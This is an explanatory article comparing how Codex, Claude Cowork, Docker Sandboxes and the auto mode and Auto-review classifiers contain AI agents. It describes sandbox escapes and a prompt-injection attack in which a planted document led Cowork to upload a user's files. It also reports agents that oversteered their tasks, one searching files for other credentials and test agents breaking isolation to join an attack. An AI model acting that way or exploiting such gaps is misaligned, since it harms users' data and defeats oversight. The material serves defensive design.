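Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs its commands in a sandbox by default, whereas Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. On macOS and Linux, Codex uses the same operating-system tools as Claude Code, Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Windows had nothing that suited a programming agent, so OpenAI's engineers built a sandbox from parts Microsoft had designed for other purposes. *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026), the Japanese edition of a November post called *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes the sandbox as a layer of defence on top of the model's training.

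### Where Codex can act and when it must ask

Users control Codex through two settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page, describes three modes:

- **Read-only**: Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- **Workspace-write**: Codex can read files, edit those in the workspace and run routine commands there.
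- **Full access**: Codex runs commands with no file or network limits.

The common approval policies are "untrusted", under which Codex asks before running any command outside a set it treats as safe, "on-request", under which it asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and "never". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how the two settings combine:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
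|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On-request | Codex reads freely and asks before doing anything else |
| Read-only | Never | Codex can only read |
| Workspace-write | Untrusted | Codex edits files in the workspace but asks before most commands |
| Workspace-write | On-request | Codex works freely in the workspace and asks before going beyond it or using the network |
| Workspace-write | Never | Codex does what it can inside the sandbox |
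| Full access | Never | Codex can do anything the user's account can do, without asking |

The "never" policy is therefore safer than it sounds as long as the sandbox stays on, because a command that exceeds the limits fails and Codex has to find another way to do the job. Users can turn off the prompts and leave Codex working unattended with the limits still in place.

By default, Codex uses workspace-write with on-request approval, and the user reviews the requests. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, gave these settings in September 2026, by which time OpenAI's desktop app called the agent ChatGPT. The app's menu shows full access and Auto-review, which sends approval requests to a second model, only after the user enables each in the settings. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative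 snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the default sandbox.

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, but it can write only in the workspace and temporary folders and cannot make network connections. When it starts in a folder without version control, it recommends read-only mode instead, because the user couldn't easily undo its changes. It would recommend this mode for the folder of invoices, and a summary requires only read access.

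In workspace-write mode, Codex also makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, along with two folders that can hold agent settings. This is stricter than Claude Code's rule. Under this rule, a clean-up script like the one in the September deletion could still destroy the working files, but not the commits the developer could restore them from. Saving a new commit writes to `.git`, so it needs approval.

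### The Windows tools that OpenAI rejected

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. Users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access, which let it run commands without approval. Wiesen considered three existing Windows tools before building a new one.

AppContainer, Windows' own sandbox for apps, enforces a strong boundary, but it doesn't solve the usual difficulty with least privilege: the developer has to know in advance what access the app will need. Codex's developers can't know this because Codex runs whatever a programming task calls for, including Git, Python, package installers and programs that nobody listed beforehand.

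Windows Sandbox is a lightweight virtual machine that opens a fresh Windows desktop and discards everything in it when the session ends. It can run almost any program and isolates it well. But Codex has to work with the user's real project and tools, and moving them in and out of a temporary desktop would take extra machinery. Windows Home, the edition on many personal computers, does not include Windows Sandbox.

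The remaining candidate was Mandatory Integrity Control, which labels programs and files with a level of trust, such as low, medium or high. A program at a low level can't write to a file at a higher one, even if the file's other permissions allow it. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and labelled the workspace low too. But any other program running at the low level could then have written to the user's project. Wiesen considered this riskier than a permission that only Codex's sandbox could use.

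### The unelevated sandbox

Wiesen wanted the first version to work without elevation, the Windows term for giving a program administrator rights. That version used Windows' existing file permissions.

Windows identifies every user, group and login session by a security identifier, or SID. Each file and folder has an access control list, which names the SIDs that may read, change or run it. Each running program has a token, an object that records its identity and privileges. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the program's token with the file's list.

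A write-restricted token adds a check for writes. It contains a short list of extra SIDs, and Windows allows a write only if both the account the program runs under and at least one SID on the list have permission. For reads, Windows checks only the account's permission.

Windows also accepts SIDs that belong to no real user. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write and delete in the workspace and in any other folders the user had chosen, but not in the protected folders. It then ran each command with a write-restricted token whose short list held the SIDs for `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in group that covers all users. A command could read whatever the user could read, but in practice it could write only where `sandbox-write` had permission.

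Because that list includes Everyone, the extra check also succeeds in any folder whose permissions already let Everyone write to it. OpenAI's *Windows* says Codex may warn about such folders, which the sandbox can't fully protect until someone corrects their permissions.

The network limit was much weaker. Windows Firewall can block a program's traffic, but adding a rule generally requires administrator rights. Codex instead gave each command settings that sent its web traffic to a dead address, and made common remote access tools fail. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program with its own networking code could ignore the settings and connect anyway, as many harmless programs do. Such a program got an unrestricted connection, unlike in Claude Code's sandbox. Since it could also read almost every file on the computer, the unelevated sandbox was much better at preventing damage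 than leaks.

### Separate accounts and a firewall

Wiesen decided that a reliable network limit was worth asking for administrator rights, but those rights were not enough. A firewall rule can apply to a user account or a program file, but not to a SID on a token's short list. A rule against Codex would have missed the programs that Codex starts. A rule against Python would have blocked the user's own Python programs too, and a rule against the user's account would have blocked every program the user ran.

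The sandboxed commands needed their own account, so in the current design, the elevated sandbox, Codex creates two local accounts on the computer, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account and does not apply to the online one.

A separate setup program creates the accounts and the rule after the user approves an administrator prompt, so the main Codex program can keep running with ordinary rights. The setup program also encrypts the two accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them. Otherwise, a command running offline might be able to log in to the online account.

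Windows does not normally let one user read another user's personal folder, so commands that had worked before would have failed to read the user's files when run from the new sandbox accounts. The setup program therefore gives these accounts permission to read that folder and the main folders for Windows and installed programs. It does this in the background because it can take a long time. Wiesen describes the list of folders as best-effort. If a command still can't read a folder, the user can grant access for the session.

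Windows also stopped the main program from starting a command with a restricted token that belonged to another account, so OpenAI added a small program called the command runner. Codex starts the runner under a sandbox account, and the runner creates the restricted token and starts the command.

### One write and one network request

Suppose the agent in the folder task is working on Windows, and the user has accepted workspace-write mode for `C:\Invoices`. It writes the same invoice script as in the Claude Code example. Saving the script's summary takes four steps:

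1. The model requests the command. Codex, running as the user, finds that the current settings allow it without approval.
2. Codex starts the command runner under the offline account.
3. The runner creates a write-restricted token and starts the script with it. Any program that the script starts has the same limits.
4. The script tries to save `C:\Invoices\summary.txt`. Windows checks that the offline account may write there, and that a SID on the token's short list may do so too. In the workspace, `sandbox-write` has that permission, so Windows saves the file.

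If a mistake in the script sends the summary to the photographs folder, Windows blocks the write because `sandbox-write` has no permission there. The same check applies to deletions. Windows attaches permissions to the files and folders themselves, so a junction from the workspace to the photographs should not bypass this check.

When the script requests the exchange rates, Windows Firewall matches the connection to the offline account and blocks it, regardless of the script's settings or networking code. Under the on-request policy, Codex can then ask the user to approve network access.

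In workspace-write mode, one setting turns on the network for all commands, which can then reach any site by default. A user who turns it on just to get exchange rates also makes it possible for a manipulated script to send the invoices to a stranger. Codex has a proxy that restricts commands to an allowlist, but the user has to turn it on separately. With the proxy on, commands can't reach any outside site until the user adds one to the allowlist. OpenAI warns that the proxy's protection against misleading network addresses is incomplete, and recommends a further limit elsewhere for anyone who faces that kind of attack.

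### Costs of the Windows design

On macOS, Codex can generate new Seatbelt rules whenever it needs different limits. On Windows, the limits are permissions on the user's real files, so applying them to a large workspace can be slow, and changing them later is difficult.

They can also interfere with other software. Wiesen described the unelevated version's changes as not particularly invasive, because they concern only a SID that nothing else uses. The elevated version also gives two new accounts permission to read the user's files. According to Gadget Hacks, some users found these accounts in the permissions of entire second drives, and some entries remained after they uninstalled Codex. Some could also no longer use their SSH keys, because the Windows SSH software rejects a private key that too many accounts can read. OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon and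 that users who objected could switch to the unelevated sandbox. That version doesn't have the firewall rule.

Other users end up with the weaker, unelevated sandbox without choosing it. Codex may fall back to it if the user declines the administrator prompt, or if an employer's policy blocks the new accounts or firewall changes needed for setup. Such policies are common on company laptops, the main subject of OpenAI's troubleshooting advice. These laptops may hold some of the most confidential files, so the fallback is a poor long-term arrangement for them. OpenAI advises users to work with their IT team to set up the elevated version. Users can also run Codex inside WSL2, where it uses the Linux sandbox.

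Developers of other agents may not have to build all this themselves. On 7 October 2026, Microsoft released Execution Containers, a tool that lets a developer declare which files, network connections and other resources a program may use. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) cautions that the descriptions of how well the tool enforces these limits come from Microsoft itself.

### Keeping secrets away from commands

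The default modes limit writing much more than reading on every operating system. To let users keep particular files private, OpenAI has been developing permission profiles, still in beta in mid-2026. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile can block commands from reading a named file or any file whose name matches a pattern. It can also block reading of the whole disk except the workspace and the folders that common tools need. In the folder task, the user could come close to least privilege by combining this narrow profile with a rule against reading the password file.

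If macOS can't enforce a profile, Codex refuses to run the command. On Linux and Windows, it also refuses combinations of rules that the sandbox doesn't support, and the unelevated Windows sandbox supports fewer combinations. Refusing is safer than Claude Code's default of continuing without a sandbox.

Profiles do not cover MCP servers, browser tools or connectors to other services. Codex always asks for approval before it calls a connector's tool labelled "destructive". This protects the user only if the tool's developer has labelled it correctly.

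Codex's cloud version runs in containers on servers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase with network access can use the user's stored secrets to install the software that the project needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, so the agent never has them, but it also can't do any job that requires one. The agent works offline unless the user allows otherwise.

### OpenAI's own configuration

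*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company sets up Codex for its own staff. Administrators set requirements that staff can't override. In the published example, these permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so employees who tire of approval prompts can't switch to full access.

The company manages a list of network destinations. Codex can reach the expected ones, can't reach blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The example allows OpenAI's own sites and a Microsoft login page, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. For web searches, Codex uses an index that OpenAI maintains, not live pages. This makes it harder for a stranger to get newly planted text to the agent, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

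Codex keeps its login credentials, and those for MCP servers, in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for secrets. The keychain does not protect keys that people leave in ordinary files, such as the token the agent found at PocketOS. Staff have to log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which lets the company apply its own controls and record what Codex does.

OpenAI also sets rules for particular commands. Some let Codex run certain common commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub or checking a server's state. Others block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Each exception to the sandbox has to be narrow, as with Claude Code's similar list.

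The company also logs users' requests, approval decisions, tool results, and connections that the proxy allowed or blocked. An ordinary security log might show that a program changed a file, but not why. When security software reports something unusual, an AI agent compares the event with the Codex logs and sends its analysis to the security team, which can then see whether the user asked for the action.

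These logs can themselves contain private data. OpenAI's example configuration for its own staff records the full text of prompts, but its public documentation advises leaving this off unless an organisation's policy explicitly permits it. OpenAI gives no figures for how many harmful actions its configuration has stopped or missed.

### Effects outside the sandbox

A sandbox limits a command while it runs, but the files the command writes remain afterwards. OpenAI warns that other programs or people may later run those files without the sandbox's limits. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar, reports seven ways around the sandboxes of Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most of them, trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on files that the agent was allowed to write. The researchers list five as fixed, including both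 that involved Codex, although one of those entries covers three products without specifying which of them were fixed. The other two were in Google's Antigravity. Google accepted the reports but lowered their severity because it judged the attacks hard to carry out, and Cohen and colleagues mention no fix.

Isolation between agents has also failed at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that test agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and taken part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and 700 joining the attack. Because this happened in a test environment, it does not show how well the Codex sandbox works on a user's computer.

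## Claude Cowork: running an office agent's code in a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as sorting files, writing reports and building spreadsheets. Anthropic designed it to run commands in a virtual machine that holds only what the user chooses to share, whereas the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex restrict commands that run on the user's real system. Since October 2026, new tasks on personal plans have run on Anthropic's servers, but some organisations still use the local design.

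### Why office users need a fixed boundary

An approval prompt protects files only if the person reading it can tell whether the action is safe. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that deletes every temporary file in a folder. A developer can work out which files it will delete, but an office worker who can't read the command has to either approve it on trust or refuse it and stop the work.

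Anthropic therefore decided that the boundary should be absolute and always on when the typical user lacks the expertise to judge exceptions. The user picks a folder at the start, which takes no technical knowledge, and the agent's commands then run within that limit. Claude for Government, an edition for public agencies, still uses a local virtual machine, and Anthropic says this is why shell commands there need no approval.

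The virtual machine is slower than an operating-system sandbox because a whole simulated computer has to start before any command can run. Anthropic also considers too much friction for experts a failure, so it gave developers the lighter sandbox and office users the virtual machine.

### The first design

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. The machine used the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows, and had its own Linux kernel, file system and list of running programs. The only folders from the real computer that appeared in it were the workspace and a `.claude` folder.

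Suppose the user chooses the folder of invoices. If the agent's script mistakenly tries to save its summary to the user's photographs, it fails because the virtual machine doesn't contain them. The virtual machine doesn't contain the user's SSH keys either, so the script can't read them, whereas a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default. The script can still read the password file because it is in the chosen folder.

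The user's credentials stayed in the host computer's keychain. The virtual machine received a token with reduced permissions that worked for one session, and Anthropic could cancel it without affecting the user's login.

Claude Code can make exceptions to its sandbox, but in Cowork's first design, no program on the host computer could authorize a command to run outside the virtual machine.

Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine. Two work from outside its kernel, so they should hold even if the agent gains full control of its operating system. The other four depend on that operating system, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the first two provide most of the isolation.

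Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that the security firm Accomplish AI has since gotten an agent out of the local virtual machine on a Mac. The agent could then read and change files outside the shared folder. The firm estimated that about half a million macOS users had been potentially vulnerable. Anthropic classed the report as "informative" and released no specific patch, but the latest version of Cowork already ran in the cloud by default. This was a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on a customer. Still, the agent escaped after gaining full control inside the virtual machine, which is the case the outer mechanisms were supposed to cover.

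### What moved out of the machine

When Cowork ran entirely inside the virtual machine, the agent stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and the user was left with a frozen program and no help. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's computer but continued to run code inside the virtual machine. Claude could then still answer the user and help find the fault if the virtual machine failed.

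According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, shell commands and any code Claude writes run in the virtual machine, which filters their network traffic, restricts the system functions they can use and keeps sessions separate. Claude's conversation, its tools for reading and writing files, and its web fetches run directly on the computer, where a permission system in the desktop app enforces the user's choice of folders and the organisation's network settings.

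Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still controls the code that the agent runs. That holds for scripts, which can do the most damage in the shortest time, as the September deletion showed. The claim is less convincing for the file tools, which used to be inside the hypervisor's boundary and now depend on checks in an application that Anthropic wrote. In a review of its products, Anthropic itself advises suspicion of custom components like this one.

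The later design handles failure more safely than Claude Code's default. When the virtual machine is unavailable, the file and web tools keep working, but commands return an error instead of running without protection.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, or local connectors, out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when it was updated, and some could not work because they needed a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs. They run with the same permissions as the user's other programs, so the virtual machine does not restrict a faulty or hostile one.

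This weakens the original argument for a fixed boundary, because someone who can't judge a shell command probably can't judge a connector either. Company administrators can turn off local servers and desktop extensions on the computers they manage. A person working at home has to decide alone, and Anthropic advises choosing verified extensions from its directory.

### Three kinds of folder access

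Within the shared folder, the virtual machine's boundary offers no protection, so Cowork's design also included three modes of access. They differ in which of the basic harms to files they prevent:

| Mode | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Changing and deleting files | Reading files, and so leaking them |
| Read-write without deletion | Deleting files | Reading files and changing their contents |
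| Read-write | Nothing inside the folder | Reading, changing and deleting files |

Read-only access is enough to summarise the invoices if the summary is saved elsewhere. The middle mode suits tasks such as correcting a spreadsheet in place. It would stop a clean-up script from deleting files, but a program that is allowed to write to a file can usually replace everything in it, and an overwritten invoice is lost unless there is a backup. In every mode, Cowork has to follow links before it checks a path, for the reason explained in the September case.

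An organisation can also decide which folders its staff may share with Claude. The "on third-party" edition of Claude Desktop lets administrators list the permitted folders and mark any of them read-only. Employees could then work in their own folders and consult a shared reference folder without being able to damage it. Anthropic warns administrators not to list a whole home folder, because it holds SSH keys and Claude can read every listed folder, including those marked read-only. Marking the home folder read-only would not fully prevent changes either, because the setting does not apply to the app's Code sessions.

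Cowork has a separate protection against deletion, which Anthropic added after a user lost files. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the user has to select "Allow" before Claude can permanently delete anything. This approval prompt is better than one asking to run a command, because a question about deleting files is easier to understand. It can still fail if the user has asked Claude to tidy a folder and doesn't look closely at which files it is about to delete.

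Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises people to create a dedicated working folder, keep backups, and avoid sharing sensitive files such as financial documents. The advice is sound, but someone who wants help with invoices can't easily avoid sharing financial documents.

### The leak through an approved address

None of the folder modes stops an agent from reading a file and sending it elsewhere. Egress control was meant to prevent this by letting code in the virtual machine connect only to addresses on an allowlist. The allowlist had to include Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it.

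Outside researchers found that this entry was enough to leak a user's files. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported the flaw on 16 January, shortly after Cowork's release, and described it as an existing weakness in Claude that also affected Cowork.

The attack began with a document in the shared folder that contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the credential to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The network check allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

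The virtual machine worked as designed throughout. The agent was allowed to read the folder and to contact Anthropic. But Anthropic stores files for many customers at the same address, so who received the upload depended on the credential, which nothing checked.

Anthropic fixed the leak by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so a manipulated agent can still contact Anthropic but can't use someone else's account to do it. The proxy also blocks a type of request that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

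Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, where an upload from a manipulated Cowork session looks the same as a customer's upload from their own account. Only the virtual machine has the information that the request came from another user's session.

This position has a drawback because the proxy shares a machine with the code it checks. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with a reference monitor, which is harder to guarantee for a proxy inside the boundary than for one outside it. Anthropic's cloud version has a proxy outside the sandbox.

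Anthropic's main lesson was that each entry on an allowlist permits every function available at that address. It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, and now calls each entry a "capability grant". If an administrator allows a file-sharing site so that the agent can download templates, the agent may also be able to upload files to any account on that site. Tying requests to the session's token doesn't prevent this, because it covers only Anthropic's own interface. An organisation would need to add a similar check for each service it allows, or to allow fewer services.

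In October 2026, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR had found a network-filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox, another product for running code in isolation. The reported flaw could let an agent pass data to an outsider through an approved server.

Anthropic also argues that defences in the model could not have helped with the Cowork leak because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. This is true of the February exercise, in which an employee typed in the harmful request, but it seems too strong for the Cowork leak, which began with an ordinary indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's list of Cowork's protections now includes classifiers that scan untrusted content for injections. Such a classifier could have caught the document or missed it, whereas the token check does not depend on recognising the attack.

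### What company security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their staff's computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR could not inspect activity inside it. The virtual machine isolates the agent's code from the rest of the computer, including the EDR software, which detects the virtual machine as a single program and cannot read its contents.

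A company that must monitor every computer may be unable to accept this. In response, Anthropic lets administrators export records of Cowork events to their own monitoring systems, but it concedes that reading records afterwards is not the same as watching live. In the invoice example, the security team might not learn which tools the agent had used until after the files were gone.

Before cloud sessions, Cowork activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their staff's use. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* now says that the Compliance API captures this activity. In Claude for Government, however, the Compliance API never records tool calls or conversations. The app keeps a detailed log of prompts, tool results and permission decisions on the user's disk, but does not send it anywhere. Agencies can export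 basic facts about each tool call, such as the tool's name and whether the user approved it, but must opt in to include the content.

The company's EDR software can't observe tasks moved to the cloud either, because those sessions run entirely outside the company's computers.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker, best known for its container software, sells similar isolation for programming agents. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that each local sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The agent runs inside the virtual machine, as in Cowork's first design, and can take administrator rights there. Docker relies on the hypervisor to contain the agent, not on restrictions within the machine.

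One of Docker's options for sharing files is a direct mount, which lets the agent change or delete anything in the user's real folder. Some of those files may later run on the user's computer, outside the sandbox, so Docker advises people to review them as they would a contribution from a stranger. Two file names can also refer to the same data on the disk. If one is in the mounted workspace, the agent can change that data even though the other name is outside, and following links doesn't prevent this.

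In clone mode, the agent can read the user's project but works on a private copy inside the virtual machine, and the user decides which changes to bring back. A script like the one in the September deletion could destroy the copy, but not the project or its Git history. For work that involves both editing and deleting, this protects files better than any of Cowork's folder modes. But clone mode requires Git, so it doesn't suit a folder of invoices. It also protects the project only from changes, since the agent can still read every file in it, including passwords the user has kept out of Git.

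A third choice gives the sandbox no project folder from the user's computer, although Docker can still share other resources that are configured separately.

Docker keeps the keys for model providers outside the virtual machine. A proxy on the user's computer adds the key to each request after it leaves the virtual machine, so a manipulated agent has no key to steal. SSH keys also stay outside, but by default a program in the virtual machine can have the user's computer sign or log in with them, so the agent can use these keys without being able to copy them. As with Cowork, local MCP servers that connect through Docker's gateway run outside the virtual machine.

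### Where Cowork tasks run now

Cowork moved to Anthropic's servers in stages. In July 2026, Android Authority reported, sessions began to run in the cloud by default, though desktop users could still choose local processing. On 6 October Anthropic removed that choice from its personal plans (Pro, Max and Ultra). Users can't switch back, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Legouge (2026), in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*, confirmed that tasks already under way on a computer could continue there.

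*A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the reasons given by Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic. Users disliked that the virtual machine used disk space and battery power and reduced speed, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

The arrangement varies more among companies. On 23 October, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) announced that a version combining Cowork with ordinary chat was generally available to large organisations, with agentic work running in the cloud. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that this version has no local option. In organisations that still have the separate Cowork, staff can run new tasks locally, and an administrator can turn off cloud sessions.

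Anthropic has thus used three arrangements:

| Part | First local design | Later local design | Cloud design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and scripts | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Local connectors | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | On the user's computer, through the desktop app |

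Each cloud session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach the user's home or company network. All its outgoing traffic goes through a proxy that it can't change or avoid, and the proxy allows only listed destinations. Credentials for connected services, such as email, never enter the sandbox.

When a task needs a local file, the session sends a request to the desktop app on the user's computer. The app can reach only the folders the user has connected, and it checks each request against the user's permissions. The session receives a copy of only the requested file. If the app is closed, the session can't reach the computer.

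This should make a mass deletion less likely, because a faulty script in the cloud works on copies, and any change to the originals has to go through the app as a separate request. The agent can still damage a connected folder, but only through tools that the app controls.

The cloud design is worse for privacy in one respect. Under the local design, a script could add up the invoices inside the virtual machine and pass only the total to the model. Under the cloud design, Anthropic's servers receive a copy of every invoice the script uses. Anthropic deletes those copies when the user deletes the session, subject to its data retention rules.

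Anthropic directs people to Claude Code in the desktop app if they need new tasks to stay on their own computer. That keeps the work local, but office users must then use a product built for people who can read commands. Its sandbox is off by default and does not run directly on Windows.

The cloud sandbox also gives only partial protection. According to Anthropic's safety guide, isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does. The network settings do not apply to web searches, web fetches or connectors, although Claude can fetch only pages that a search returned or the user shared. The largest gap is computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's real screen. Claude asks before using each application, but once the user approves one, Claude can use it to open, change or delete files in any folder, and the deletion prompt does not apply.

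## Auto mode and Auto-review: a second model that approves or blocks actions

Claude Code, Codex and Cowork sometimes pause for the user to approve an action. Since spring 2026, Claude Code and Codex have also been able to use a second language model to make that decision. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. The second model can consider what the user asked for, which a sandbox can't do, but it can also make the wrong decision.

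### How people answer approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands a programming agent proposes are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests but doesn't prove that users review permission requests less carefully, since people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

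Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or turned off prompts for at least one shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users had let Codex run any Python command outside the sandbox, which removes most of the sandbox's value. They argue that constant prompts make people less safe because tired users turn off the protection altogether. Without a second model to review actions, many users would probably have no review at all.

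### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

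The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, so 110 got past both. Adding one of these testers as a second check behind auto mode would therefore have helped very little.

The testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed level. Part of the testers' decline could be a selection effect, because those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. But the decline is consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI describe among their users.

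The testers weren't protecting their own files, and a developer with years of work on the disk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. The study used clearly dangerous commands, so the 89% is weak evidence about doubtful cases. Anthropic was also measuring a product it was about to make the default. Even so, a developer with real files at risk would have to stop more than six times as many commands as these testers did to match auto mode.

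### Which actions auto mode reviews

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most personal and team plans in August, and Anthropic's documentation from November gives it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Most actions never reach the second model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles each one in a fixed order:

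1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or force a prompt. In auto mode it sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the workspace, apart from certain protected files. The first time a file tool reads something outside the workspace, Claude Code asks the user.
3. It sends almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.

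The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and that second answer is final. This saves time and money because the slow stage runs only on the few actions that the fast one flags.

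Anthropic lets workspace edits through because they are routine and the user can review them with version control. This argument is good for code but weaker for a folder of invoices, which usually has no version history. If the agent used its editing tool to put a wrong amount in an invoice, no second model would check the change.

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. Anthropic says this prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps hostile text in files or web pages from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the user asks the agent to delete duplicate invoices and the agent picks five files, the classifier receives their names but not the contents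 that would show whether they are duplicates.

The agent still reads those results, so a separate probe scans them first. When the probe finds what looks like an injection, it adds a warning for the agent.

Anthropic wrote the classifier's instructions mainly to catch an agent that oversteps while trying to help, or that misjudges what an action will affect. The default rules treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server. Other default rules cover sending private data outside, destroying files that existed before the session, and searching for credentials. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, which resembles what happened at PocketOS, an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other tokens.

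The September deletion would have been harder to catch. The script's apparent purpose matched the job, and the classifier would not have received a listing of the disk, so it might well have had no information about the junctions. It could still have blocked the script under the rule against destroying existing files.

In August, Anthropic described a stricter category called hard denies. The classifier should never approve sending secrets or code to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This rule would have mattered in the February exercise, where a deceived employee made the harmful request. The rule still depends on the classifier recognising the leak.

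### Which actions Auto-review reviews

Auto-review, released in April 2026, has a much narrower scope. Codex already runs commands in a sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. These include running a command outside the sandbox, using a blocked network connection, writing outside the permitted folders and opening a new website in the browser. The reviewer doesn't change the sandbox's limits. Auto-review is off by default.

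In the folder task, Codex would run the invoice script without review because the script stays in the workspace. It would call the reviewer only when the script needed network access to get exchange rates. The reviewer would not check a command that deleted "duplicates" from the workspace, since the sandbox permits that, but Claude Code would normally send the same command to its classifier. Auto-review therefore does more to stop leaks than to prevent damage inside the user's chosen folder.

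The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. OpenAI says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

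OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results, while Anthropic's classifier does not. The results let OpenAI's reviewer check facts that are hidden from Anthropic's classifier, such as who owns a file, but they can also expose the reviewer to an attacker's text.

### What happens after a refusal

When they refuse an action, both systems give the agent the reason and tell it to look for a safer way to do the job, without trying to reach the same result by another route. Anthropic wanted a wrong refusal to lead to one retry instead of ending a long session. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

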